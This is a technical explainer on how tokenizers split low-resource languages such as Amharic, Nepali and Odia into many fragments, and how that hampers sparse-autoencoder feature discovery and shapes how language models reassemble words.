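# How Tokenization of Low-Resource Languages Hinders Feature Discovery in Language Models

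## Tokens, activations and sparse dictionaries

Researchers use a sparse dictionary to break the numbers that a language model computes while processing text into a small set of components called features. They hope that many of these features match concepts in the text, such as trains, legal obligation or a change of plan. The dictionary works on one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that the model processes at one position, and it can be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. Tokens are often whole words in English, but in many low-resource languages, which have little text in the data used to train models and tokenizers, they are often much smaller than a word and sometimes smaller than a letter.

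According to a University of New Mexico teaching page, GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please." into 13 tokens, one for each word and punctuation mark. It splits the French version into 19, with *voudrais* alone broken into three fragments, or tokens that cover only part of a word. Tokenizers split Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia, much more finely. Its word for train, ባቡር, has three characters, and UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, stores each as three bytes. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025), a benchmark of how well models handle the characters and words in their input, found that the tokenizers of popular open models mostly break an Amharic character into three tokens. A tokenizer that does this throughout splits ባቡር into nine tokens, none of which has any meaning on its own.

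Over whole sentences the gap can be larger still. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences. With GPT-4o's tokenizer the English sentences average about 26 tokens, and the same sentences in Santali, an Indian language with its own script, need 13.72 times as many, or roughly 358 each. (The three work for a company that has built a rival tokenizer, though anyone can repeat the counts.)

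A dictionary that covers both English and Amharic needs a feature that responds to "train" at one token position in English and somewhere among nine in Amharic. It is much harder to establish how this splitting affects the dictionary than to count the tokens. Where a concept has no working feature in a language, researchers cannot use the dictionary to study it in that language, and a monitor that relies on the dictionary will miss it. The gap is easy to overlook because the model may still represent the concept well.

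### From text to activation vectors

Every tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compares ten tokenizers with vocabularies of between about 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. Developers usually derive the vocabulary from text dominated by English, so common English words are single tokens, while words in other languages are often split into several. The amount of splitting depends on the tokenizer. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that Amharic uses 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokenizer and 2.47 times as many with that of Google's Gemma 4.

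The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. The list at one position and one layer is the activation vector, written $h$. Google's Gemma 3 4B, the main model Qian and Scherrer (2026) examined in *Language Defaults Before Content*, has 34 layers, and each vector has 2,560 numbers. A text of $n$ tokens therefore produces $34n$ vectors. A dictionary usually covers a single layer, so it gets one vector per token.

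Layers also carry information between positions, but in models of this type a position can draw only on earlier positions. At the last byte of ባቡር, the model has access to the whole word, while at the first byte it can at most guess the word from the preceding words. Detokenization, the process by which the layers combine a word's fragments into a representation of the whole, can therefore place the word's meaning at its final fragment, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

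The individual numbers in $h$ mostly have no clear meaning because the model distributes information across many of them (Wang, Yang et al., 2026, *Beyond Token Scale*). Dictionary methods instead rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that the model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors, so that $h$ is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts present. If that is right, recovering the directions recovers the concepts.

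### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually learn the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few parts. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector into feature activations $z$:

$$z = \phi\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

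and a decoder turns those back into an approximation of the original vector:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, an offset shared by all positions, from its input. It multiplies the result by $W_{\text{enc}}$, which has one row per feature, to give each feature a score, then adds $b_{\text{enc}}$ to shift each score up or down. The function $\phi$ sets most of the scores, including all negative ones, to zero, which gives the feature activations $z$. The decoder multiplies each nonzero activation by its feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then sums the results and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back.

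A dictionary normally has many more features than the activation vector has numbers. Wang and colleagues use 65,536 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an open set of dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, ranging from about 16,000 features to a million.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower a loss. With a sparsity penalty, averaged over $T$ token positions, it is

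$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,R(z_t)\right)$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error at position $t$. The penalty $R$ grows as the dictionary uses more features, or uses them more strongly, and $\lambda$ sets how much that costs relative to error. Without some such pressure an autoencoder with 65,536 features could copy its input almost exactly while separating nothing. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe the two aims, faithful reconstruction and sparsity, as being in tension, and much of the engineering in this field concerns how to trade one against the other. The common versions are:

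- L1 penalty: $R$ is the sum of the feature activations, so each feature costs in proportion to its strength.
- TopK: the encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK: the encoder keeps the largest activations across a batch of $n$ positions, up to $nK$ in total, so one position can use more than $K$ features and another fewer.
- JumpReLU: the encoder sets an activation to zero if it falls below a threshold, which training fixes separately for each feature.

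TopK and BatchTopK replace the sparsity penalty with a cap on active features. Google DeepMind (2024) argues for JumpReLU on the grounds that the original design struggled to detect whether a feature is present and estimate its strength at the same time.

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of features active at a token, generally given as an average. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a documentation page for some of these dictionaries, lists targets of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150, and recommends the middle range for most purposes. Wang and colleagues allow an average of 128, which is one feature in 512. A low L0 leaves fewer features to inspect at each position but tends to leave more of the activation vector unexplained. Qian and Scherrer point out that any analysis that works through features misses the unexplained part, $h - \hat{h}$. Searching the dictionary will not find a concept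 that lies there.

Some features end up dead, meaning they no longer activate on any input in practice. A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training on the reconstruction error doesn't change it. Wang and colleagues add an extra loss term, AuxK, to revive inactive features. Developers count dead features over their whole dataset, so a feature that fires on English but never on Amharic counts as alive. A dictionary could therefore have no dead features and still cover Amharic badly.

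### One position, one training example

The standard sparse dictionary treats each token position as an independent training example, because its loss has one term for each position and no term that links a position to its neighbours. Most of the effects of split text on sparse dictionaries follow from this independence.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, work out what the assumption amounts to. They reinterpret training as a search for the most probable feature activations given the data. On that reading the sparsity penalty plays the part of a prior, a statement of what feature activations should look like before any data come in. Because the penalty simply adds up over positions, the prior is a product (leaving out a further factor for constraints specific to each type of autoencoder):

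$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\lambda R(z_t)\right)$$

Because the prior is a product of one factor per token, it treats the features active at one token as independent of those active at the next. The factors are also identical, so the method assumes that the number of active features follows the same distribution at every position, whether the token is a whole word or one byte of a character.

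Lubana and colleagues measured real activations in two models on samples from the Pile, a mostly English text collection, and found that the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in an activation vector. They also found that the vectors grow more complex as a text goes on, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed distribution of active features.

A dictionary still gets context, because the vector $h_t$ already contains whatever the model has carried forward from earlier positions. If the model has assembled a word's meaning there, an ordinary dictionary can pick it up. The independence assumption concerns how the dictionary then treats the vectors. Shuffling them before training would not change the loss for a given set. BatchTopK makes the positions in a batch share a budget, but it still ignores which tokens were adjacent.

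The Amharic word ባቡር ("train") is split into nine tokens, so it supplies nine training examples, and in Wang and colleagues' account of the standard loss each position counts equally. If the model gathers the meaning "train" at the last byte, only one of the nine examples contains the concept. Lowering the error on the other eight requires features that describe whatever is there, which may be little more than the identity of a byte. If the model instead spreads the meaning over several positions, no single example contains all of it, and the loss gives no advantage to a feature that would join the parts. The English word *train* supplies one example, which contains the whole word. This reasoning follows from the form of the loss and doesn't show how often a model does either with real Amharic words.

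Some recent dictionaries drop this assumption. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training on pairs of adjacent tokens, with an added term that makes some features behave more similarly across the pair. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts from the observation that features in standard dictionaries already show structure over time, which the standard method does not model.

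### Discovery and detection

Discovery happens when a dictionary learns a feature for a concept during training, so it depends on the training text and loss. Detection is that feature firing when the concept occurs in a text, and it depends on the activation vector the model produces there. A feature for trains learned from English can therefore work well in English but fail to fire on ባቡር, the Amharic word for "train".

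A model can also use a signal that its dictionary doesn't capture. Qian and Scherrer copied activation vectors from one run of Gemma 3 4B into another and found that adding a single direction at certain middle layers was enough to switch the output to English. No set of dictionary features reproduced the effect. The signal concerned the language of the output rather than the meaning of a word, so the result shows only that a dictionary can miss a signal the model uses.

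For detection, the clearest case in this literature is in English, where heavy splitting is not to blame. Wang and colleagues looked at backtracking, the moment in a chain of reasoning when the writer abandons one approach and tries another. Writers often mark it with "wait", though they needn't, and people also say "wait" when they are merely asking someone to stand by a door. Once the researchers had removed such cue words, two token-level dictionaries caught fewer than 5% of the cases. A dictionary trained on averages over longer stretches of text caught 66%. (It is the researchers' own proposal, so an independent repeat would be welcome.)

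If the feature tracked the word "wait" all along, this was arguably a labeling error rather than a failure of detection, because the dictionary had not discovered backtracking. Any feature that looks right in English could be mislabeled in the same way. A supposed "train" feature may respond to the concept of a train or to the token *train*, and English text alone is often not enough to tell which.

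Song and colleagues study reasoning in Thai, Korean, Swahili and Vietnamese, though Korean counts as low-resource only under a broad definition. They hypothesize that the same problem posed in a low-resource language may trigger the relevant computations more weakly, at different positions, or not at all. Each possibility would affect detection with a sparse dictionary differently. A weak response can fall below a JumpReLU threshold and be recorded as zero. A response at an unexpected position can still be found by checking every fragment of the word. If the model never produces the relevant direction, no way of reading the existing features will help.

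## How tokenizers split under-represented scripts

Most current language models split text with a form of byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by joining the symbols that most often appear next to each other in a sample of text. This favours English, which dominates most samples. UTF-8 also puts many scripts at a disadvantage before any counting starts, and for some languages a rule that suits English stops the tokenizer from joining the symbols, however much text it is trained on.

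### Byte-pair encoding

The GPT and Llama families use byte-level BPE, as Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, note. It starts with 256 tokens, one for each value a byte can take. Developers then run it on a sample of text, before they train the model itself:

1. Write the sample as UTF-8 bytes.
2. Count every pair of adjacent tokens.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token, add that token to the vocabulary, and replace the pair with it throughout the sample.
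4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches its fixed size.

To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order in which it learned them.

Suppose the sample contains *the* 1,000 times, *then* 200 times and ሰላም, the Amharic word for "peace", three times. The pairs *t*+*h* and *h*+*e* both occur 1,200 times, so the first merge makes *th* and the second makes *the*. The third makes *then*, from a pair that occurs 200 times. The most frequent remaining pair is from the Amharic word, with nine occurrences. If the vocabulary has room for just three merges, *the* and *then* are single tokens and ሰላም is still nine bytes. Real vocabularies have room for a hundred thousand merges or more, but many more pairs compete for them, because BPE ranks pairs from all languages together by their counts over the whole sample.

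In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) isolated the effect of a language's share of the training sample. He trained tokenizers with 50,000-token vocabularies on 48 million bytes of French and English parliamentary text, varying only the proportion of French. With no French in the sample, French sentences needed about 1.82 times as many tokens as their English equivalents. At 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Adding more French after that helped little and made English tokenization worse. These figures won't carry over to Amharic, because French is well-resourced and shares a script with English, but the experiment shows that a modest share can provide most of the benefit.

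Words in a rare script also need more merges. Lee and colleagues point out that a basic Latin letter takes one byte in UTF-8 while other characters take two or more. The word *the* needs two merges to become one token and ሰላም needs six, although both words have three characters.

### Three characters, nine bytes

The bytes of ሰላም, in the usual hexadecimal notation, are:

| Character | Sound | UTF-8 bytes |
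|---|---|---|
| ሰ | se | E1 88 B0 |
| ላ | la | E1 88 8B |
| ም | m | E1 88 9D |

All three characters begin with E1 88, as do 61 others. Together, these 64 characters cover eight consonant series in eight forms each, so a token for E1 88 has no meaning and doesn't identify a sound. The byte E1 alone is even less informative, since the basic letters of Burmese, Georgian and Khmer also start with it. The third byte tells the characters apart, but only in combination with the first two. For example, 8B completes ላ (*la*) after E1 88 and ቋ (*qwa*) after E1 89.

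In the toy sample, the fourth merge would join E1 and 88, cutting ሰላም from nine tokens to six. Every remaining pair in the word then occurs three times. The tokenizer could complete a character next, or it could just as well join B0 to the following E1 88, creating a token with the end of one character and the start of another. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (Land and Arnett, 2025) counts such partial characters among the faults of byte-based BPE.

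Amharic makes this worse because a grammatical change can alter just part of a character. Its script, Ge'ez, writes a consonant and its vowel as one sign. *MoVoC* (2025), which proposes a tokenizer for Ge'ez-script languages, gives the example of ጻፈ ("he wrote"), which becomes ጻፍኩ ("I wrote"). The second character changes from ፈ to ፍ, and in UTF-8 only the third byte differs. A tokenizer that splits these characters into bytes leaves part of the verb's ending in a token that could also belong to dozens of other characters.

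Some tokenizers start from characters instead. They put the characters that occur often enough in the sample into the vocabulary and merge those, while keeping 256 byte tokens in reserve. When a character is missing from the vocabulary, the tokenizer writes it as its separate UTF-8 bytes, which is byte fallback. These reserve bytes don't merge with one another, so the outcome for a given character is all or nothing. If the vocabulary has all three characters of ሰላም but no longer piece of the word, the word takes three tokens. With one character missing it takes five, and with all three missing it takes nine. Byte-level BPE has no such jump, and depending on its merges it can give any number from one to nine. (Many papers use "byte fallback" for both designs.)

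*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found this kind of divide across writing systems. It scored 169 scripts on four tokenizers by how many tokens their text requires. The scores form two clusters, separated at about 3.5, and the paper classifies a script as byte fallback when its score is above that value on all four tokenizers. The clusters are consistent with the idea that a script gets either a substantial share of the vocabulary or almost none. However, the classification is based on the scores and not on an inspection of the tokens, so the gap is better supported than this explanation for it.

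### Rules that block merges

Before BPE runs, most tokenizers split the text into chunks with a pattern-matching rule called the pre-tokenizer. BPE can merge only within a chunk, so a phrase like "the cat" can't become one token. The rule in OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) treats a word as an unbroken run of Unicode letters, and many later models inherited it.

In Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, most vowels are signs attached to a consonant. Unicode classes these signs as combining marks and not as letters, so the GPT-2 rule ends the word at each one. It cuts नेपाली ("Nepali"), which has three consonants and three vowel signs, into six chunks. Since every chunk needs at least one token, the number of tokens $|T(s)|$ in a text $s$ can never fall below the number of chunks $|P(s)|$:

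$$|T(s)| \geq |P(s)|$$

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, found the problem while building an English-Nepali tokenizer. Nepali took about 4.4 tokens per word, and the count did not change when they twice added more Nepali text. They then trained two tokenizers on identical data, one with the letters-only rule and one whose rule also accepts marks. Nepali took 4.78 tokens per word with the letters-only rule and 1.58 with the other. The letters-only rule had already split the words into chunks that required at least 4.67 tokens per word, so BPE had almost nothing left to merge. When they raised the Nepali share of the sample from 5% to 95%, the count changed by 1.7% under the letters-only rule and by 33.9% under the rule that accepts marks. More data helped French in Serval's experiment because the French words had reached BPE whole.

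The rule produces extra chunks in all 17 languages with such vowel signs that Regmi and colleagues checked, from 1.47 times as many in Tibetan to 9.02 times as many in Thai. It produces no extra chunks in English, Russian, Korean or Chinese. Arabic is mostly unaffected because modern prose leaves out its vowel marks, but when the researchers restored the marks in one sentence, the number of chunks rose 6.5 times. They also found the rule in 63.3% of the 1,345 popular text-generation models they could classify. The rule does not necessarily harm all of these models, since it makes no difference to one that only handles English.

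Amharic is an exception. Its script also combines consonants with vowels, but Unicode gives each combination its own letter. Chaudhary (2026) found in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* that switching between the two rules makes no difference to Amharic. The problem there is too few merges, which more Amharic text could in principle supply.

For Nepali the two causes can be separated. Chaudhary splits the number of tokens a Nepali text needs, relative to its English equivalent, into three factors. For Meta's Llama 3 they are roughly:

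$$2.58 \approx 0.79 \times 2.77 \times 1.18$$

The first factor is what the ratio would be if every chunk under a mark-aware rule became one token. The second is how many times more chunks the letters-only rule creates, and the third is the average number of tokens per chunk. DeepSeek-V3, whose rule accepts marks, has a similar ratio of 2.97, but its second factor is about 1 and its third is 3.71 because it has few merges for Nepali. Llama 3's merges for Nepali are reasonably good, but its rule is poor, so extending the finished model's vocabulary with more merges can't bring its ratio below about 2.2.

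The rule also affects what the fragments contain. Llama 3 uses a variant in which a vowel sign can join the letters after it, so नेपाली becomes four chunks, romanized as *n*, *ep*, *āl* and *ī*. Two of these pair a vowel with the consonant of the next syllable. Chaudhary reports that 55% of Llama 3's Nepali tokens begin with a combining mark, which no well-formed syllable does. With GPT-4o's mark-aware rule, 26% still do, because BPE also splits words.

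Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 monolingual tokenizers for 97 languages. Even with the same amount of training text and the same vocabulary size, tokenizers for different languages produced widely different numbers of tokens for the same content. One factor was how often a language uses spaces, since most pre-tokenizers split text at spaces. The three best predictors together explained only 30% of the variation.

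### Three measures of splitting

Researchers mostly use three figures to describe how finely a tokenizer cuts a language. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. Bytes per token is the size of a text in UTF-8 divided by its token count, so a higher value means longer tokens. The token ratio compares translations. For sentences $x_i$ in a language $L$ and in English, it is

$$R_L = \frac{\sum_i |T(x_i^{L})|}{\sum_i |T(x_i^{\text{en}})|}$$

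The measures can disagree badly. Regmi and colleagues and Chaudhary ran GPT-4o's tokenizer on the same collection of translated sentences, with these results:

| Measure | English | Nepali |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 1.23 | 2.32 |
| Tokens for the same text (English = 1) | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Bytes per token | 4.95 | 7.84 |

Nepali is 1.9 times as fragmented as English by fertility and 1.6 times by token ratio. By bytes per token, it appears less fragmented than English.

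Fertility, the number of tokens per word, depends on what counts as a word. Nepali uses about 15% fewer words than English for these sentences, so comparing fertility overstates how many more tokens Nepali needs for the same message. Arnett and colleagues reject fertility for comparisons between languages, and mention an Eastern Canadian Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Thai doesn't put spaces between words. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026), a comparison of seven tokenizers on 100 languages, counts tokens per character for Thai, which gives 0.37 with Google's Gemma 3. That figure can't be compared with the English figure of 1.3 tokens per word. Somide's Amharic figures are also per word, so they don't directly show how many tokens the same message needs.

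Bytes per token doesn't account for how many bytes each character takes. Devanagari characters take three bytes each, so a token of 7.84 bytes holds fewer than three of them, plus perhaps a space. Based on the table, the Nepali text is about 2.5 times as large as the English in bytes. If the tokenizer had no merges for Nepali, every byte would be a token and the token ratio would be about 12.6. Santali's ratio of 13.72 with GPT-4o is similar, which suggests that the tokenizer splits Santali into little more than single bytes.

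The token ratio avoids both problems, but it needs translated text and depends on how well the tokenizer handles English. The tokenizer of Anthropic's current Claude models splits English into unusually many tokens, which lowers the ratio. Serval measured its French ratio at 1.45, which looks better than Llama 3's 1.58, even though Claude's tokenizer used about 122,000 tokens for the French text and the tokenizer of the French company Mistral used 71,000.

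Averages don't show where tokenizers split words. Arimbur and colleagues compared token boundaries in Hindi and Marathi words with the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word. For every tokenizer they tested, at most 35% of the splits within words fell on a morpheme boundary. Fertility is arguably the most relevant of the three figures for a sparse dictionary because it counts positions per word. But a fertility of 2 could mean that every word has two tokens, or that half have one and half have three. Gubler also reports the percentage of words that need more than one token, which distinguishes these cases.

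### Which languages and which tokenizers

Serval credits Petrov and colleagues (2023) and Ahia and colleagues (2023) with documenting the gap and its effect on prices. Ratios reached 15 at the time, but these measurements predate the tokenizers in use now.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) measured the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 on parallel text in 111 languages. Odia, a language of eastern India, needs about ten times as many tokens as English, even though the texts have similar numbers of characters. Hindi needs more than four times as many. The paper found that languages with less available data tend to need more tokens, but that script was the stronger predictor. Hindi, which it classes as high-resource, needs far more tokens than many lower-resource languages in the Latin script.

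Other measurements agree with these. Chaudhary found that Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 split text identically in the five languages he checked. Arimbur and colleagues measured 9.73 tokens per word for Odia and 4.43 for Hindi with Qwen2.5, and Serval measured 4.56 for Hindi with Qwen3 on a different set of news translations. Greek shows a similar effect. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that Qwen3 uses 5.73 tokens per Greek word, while Llama 4 uses only 2.29.

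Official support for a language doesn't guarantee that a model will tokenize it well. Mehta and colleagues note that Qwen3 tokenizes Odia and Burmese, which it supports, far worse than Māori and Amharic, which it doesn't. Māori uses Latin letters, and Amharic probably does better because each character covers a whole syllable and the letters-only rule that breaks up Odia and Burmese doesn't split it.

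The choice of tokenizer can matter as much as the choice of language. These are token ratios that Arimbur and colleagues measured for five languages of India:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | Mistral-Nemo | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 4.43 | 1.79 | 1.31 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 7.23 | 2.56 | 1.62 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 9.73 | 12.93 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 8.93 | 12.45 | 1.81 |
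| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.94 | 1.87 | 1.78 |

The tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o removed most of the gap with English for Hindi and Malayalam. Odia still takes five times as many tokens as English, and Santali does slightly worse than it did with GPT-4's tokenizer. Mistral's tokenizer handles Hindi efficiently but Odia very inefficiently. The tokenizer from Sarvam, an Indian company, keeps the ratio to English at 2.5 or below for all 25 language and script pairs in the study, so high ratios for these scripts are not inevitable. Mizo, which uses the Latin script, has a ratio close to 2 on every tokenizer, so newer tokenizers have hardly helped it.

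Other developers have made similar progress for some languages. For Nepali, Chaudhary reports a fall from 4.42 to 2.20 between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and from 2.58 to 1.83 between Llama 3 and Llama 4. Both newer tokenizers accept combining marks and have larger vocabularies, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed. For Amharic, Somide reports 9.68 tokens per word with the tokenizers of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and still 7.36 with OpenAI's newer one. Gemma 4 and Llama 4 do far better than the rest on both Amharic and Tigrinya, which also uses the Ge'ez script. On Tigrinya, Gemma 4 uses 2.82 tokens per word, compared with 8.86 for GPT-4.

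A larger vocabulary doesn't by itself reduce splitting. Gubler found that Gemma 3, with about 262,000 tokens, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, with about 200,000, average almost the same number of bytes per token across languages. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about 164,000 and averages far fewer bytes per token because so much of its vocabulary is Chinese. In Ovcharov's Ukrainian example, Llama 3.3 splits the word for "responsibility" into four tokens and Qwen3 splits it into nine, although Qwen3 has the larger vocabulary.

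A sparse dictionary must use the tokenizer of the model it describes. Serval found that Khmer takes 2.43 times as many tokens as English with Gemma 3's tokenizer, 6.27 times as many with Qwen3's and 14.32 times as many with Mistral's. The problem is therefore much milder for someone looking for Khmer features in Gemma 3 than in Qwen3, and success in Gemma 3 may not carry over to Qwen3.

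## How a model assembles words from fragments

Detokenization determines the position and layer at which a sparse dictionary can find a word's meaning. Most of what researchers know about it comes from English words they split on purpose, because these are the easiest to check. There is much less evidence for languages whose words tokenizers split heavily, and it depends mainly on one test.

Each layer of a model has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions to the current one through a set of parallel units called heads. A small network called the MLP (also called the feed-forward network) then transforms the activation vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to this vector instead of replacing it. Since the MLP can't use other positions, only attention can bring together information from a word's fragments.

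Elhage and colleagues introduced the term "detokenization" in 2022, after finding neurons that respond to "Libertarian", a word their model received in two pieces. This history comes from Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, who looked for the process in GPT-2 by studying its weights without running it. In the first layer, the score that decides how much attention token $i$ pays to an earlier token $j$ is a sum of terms. Two of them are:

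$$\frac{e_i W e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{p_i W p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

Here $e$ is the vector for a token's identity, $p$ is the vector for its position, $W$ holds the weights of one attention head, and $\sigma$ rescales the input. The term with $e$ measures the affinity between two tokens wherever they occur. In one head, the token with the highest affinity for "tarian" is "Liber", and for "iens" it is "sap", as in *sapiens*. The position terms favour nearby tokens. GPT-2's first layer is therefore set up to attend to fragments that are both nearby and related.

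Together, the tokens "liber" and "tarian" are distinctive enough to identify a word. But many characters share the bytes that make up an Amharic word, so affinity between pairs of those byte tokens would probably reveal much less about the word.

### Decoding the last fragment

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, used a method called Patchscopes to find the layer at which a whole word becomes readable. They ran Llama 2-7B on English Wikipedia text and took the activation vector from every layer at the last fragment of a split word. They then inserted each vector in place of X in a second prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". The word counts as decoded if the model writes all of it, including the earlier fragments.

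The model could decode most words after three to five layers, though some took as many as 15. The success rate peaked at 64% with vectors from layers 5 to 7 and declined in later layers. The test failed at every layer for 22.6% of the words.

Patchscopes can overstate how much information a vector contains. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted vector. For example, a vector that contained little more than "tarian" might still lead a model to write "Libertarian" because the model has learned to associate the fragment with that word.

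In a separate experiment that didn't require the model to generate text, Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the fragments, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. They then tried to tell words from nonwords by comparing each activation vector with its nearest neighbours. With vectors from the last fragment, accuracy started near chance (50%) and reached 89% at layer 13. With vectors from the next-to-last fragment, it never exceeded 61%. The model's activations therefore show little sign of a real word until the last fragment.

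Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention gathers the fragments and the MLP then retrieves the word from an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. In the first two or three layers, the last fragment of a two-token word attends strongly to the fragment before it, and this attention then falls by up to 90%. To test the MLP's role, they split words such as *eating* into *eat* and *ing* and deleted only the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which affected about 5% of layers. This reduced the share of words they could recover from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of MLP outputs at random had little effect.

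The deletions also made the model worse at using a word. When the researchers split country names in two and asked for the capital, the model answered correctly 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% with random deletions and to 41% when they deleted the outputs that matched the country's name.

### Attention, then MLP

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process to particular components by using words for which they knew the right result. Llama 2-7B has single tokens for 8,933 of the English words they collected. They could also feed each of these words to the model in pieces, for example *table* as *ta* and *ble*, and use the vector for the intact word as the target. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two vectors near the end of the model:

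$$c = \cos\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{last fragment}},\ h^{(30)}_{\text{whole word}}\right)$$

Layer numbering starts at zero, so layer 30 is the second to last of the model's 32 layers. A canonicity near 1 means the model ends up with almost the same vector as if the tokenizer had left the word whole. Canonicity also correlates with how well the model's predictions match those for the intact word. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the top next-token prediction was the same 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

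The same word can succeed or fail depending on where the split falls. When *advanced* arrives as *ad* and *vanced*, the model continues much as it would after the whole word. When it arrives as *advance* and *d*, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the *d* were the start of *draft* or *diet*. Similarly, *med* and *ian* give a canonicity of 0.92, while *media* and *n* give 0.26. The failing splits look more natural to a reader, so cutting words at sensible places may not be enough to help a model assemble them. (These are a few striking examples, and most splits of a word differ less.)

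To separate the effects of attention and the MLP, Busigin and Pinter built thousands of pairs in which the model assembles one word well and the other badly. Some pairs share their last fragment, such as *po* + *or* (0.91) and *err* + *or* (0.48). Both words have the same token at the last position, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first fragment. Other pairs share their first fragment, such as *fo* + *lder* (0.94) and *fo* + *od* (0.51). Here attention has almost the same information to bring over, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last fragment.

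They then applied activation patching. They copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed run and let the model continue. If the copied output carries what the model needs to build *poor*, the final vector in the *error* run should move towards the vector for *poor*. The share of the gap that a copy closes is

$$g = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

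where each $c$ is the similarity to the whole-word vector of the successful word. Without patching, this similarity averages about 0.95 in the successful run and 0.43 in the failed one.

In pairs that share the last fragment, copying the attention output of Layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap, while no MLP layer closed more than 28%. In pairs that share the first fragment, the same attention output closed only 1%, while the Layer 1 MLP closed 53%. These results suggest that attention carries a signal from the first fragment to the last, and the MLP combines that signal with the last fragment.

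Attention links neighbouring words too, so Busigin and Pinter ran a control with ordinary pairs such as *the cat* and *a cat*. Copying the Layer 1 attention output closed about 6% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. For split words, copying it also raised the share of cases where the model's top prediction matched that of the intact word from 3.5% to 27.6%.

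The MLP does most of the assembly, and attention carries only a small signal. Three heads account for most of that signal, and their output aligns only slightly with the whole word's token vector (average cosine similarity 0.053). The signal depends on which fragment comes first and doesn't indicate whether assembly will succeed.

Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about how the MLP assembles words from fragments. When Busigin and Pinter raised the strength of the Layer 1 MLP output from zero to normal, canonicity climbed smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. A strict lookup would have produced a sudden jump, because the model would either find the stored word or not. Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", however, so the two accounts may be closer than they look. If the process is gradual, a sparse dictionary can receive vectors in which a word's direction is present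 but weak.

### Longer words and other models

Busigin and Pinter next split words into as many as six fragments. They copied the entire activation vector at the last position, one layer at a time, and noted the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2-7B, that was Layer 2 for two fragments, 5 for three and 6 for six. The third fragment therefore added three layers, while the next three added only one in total.

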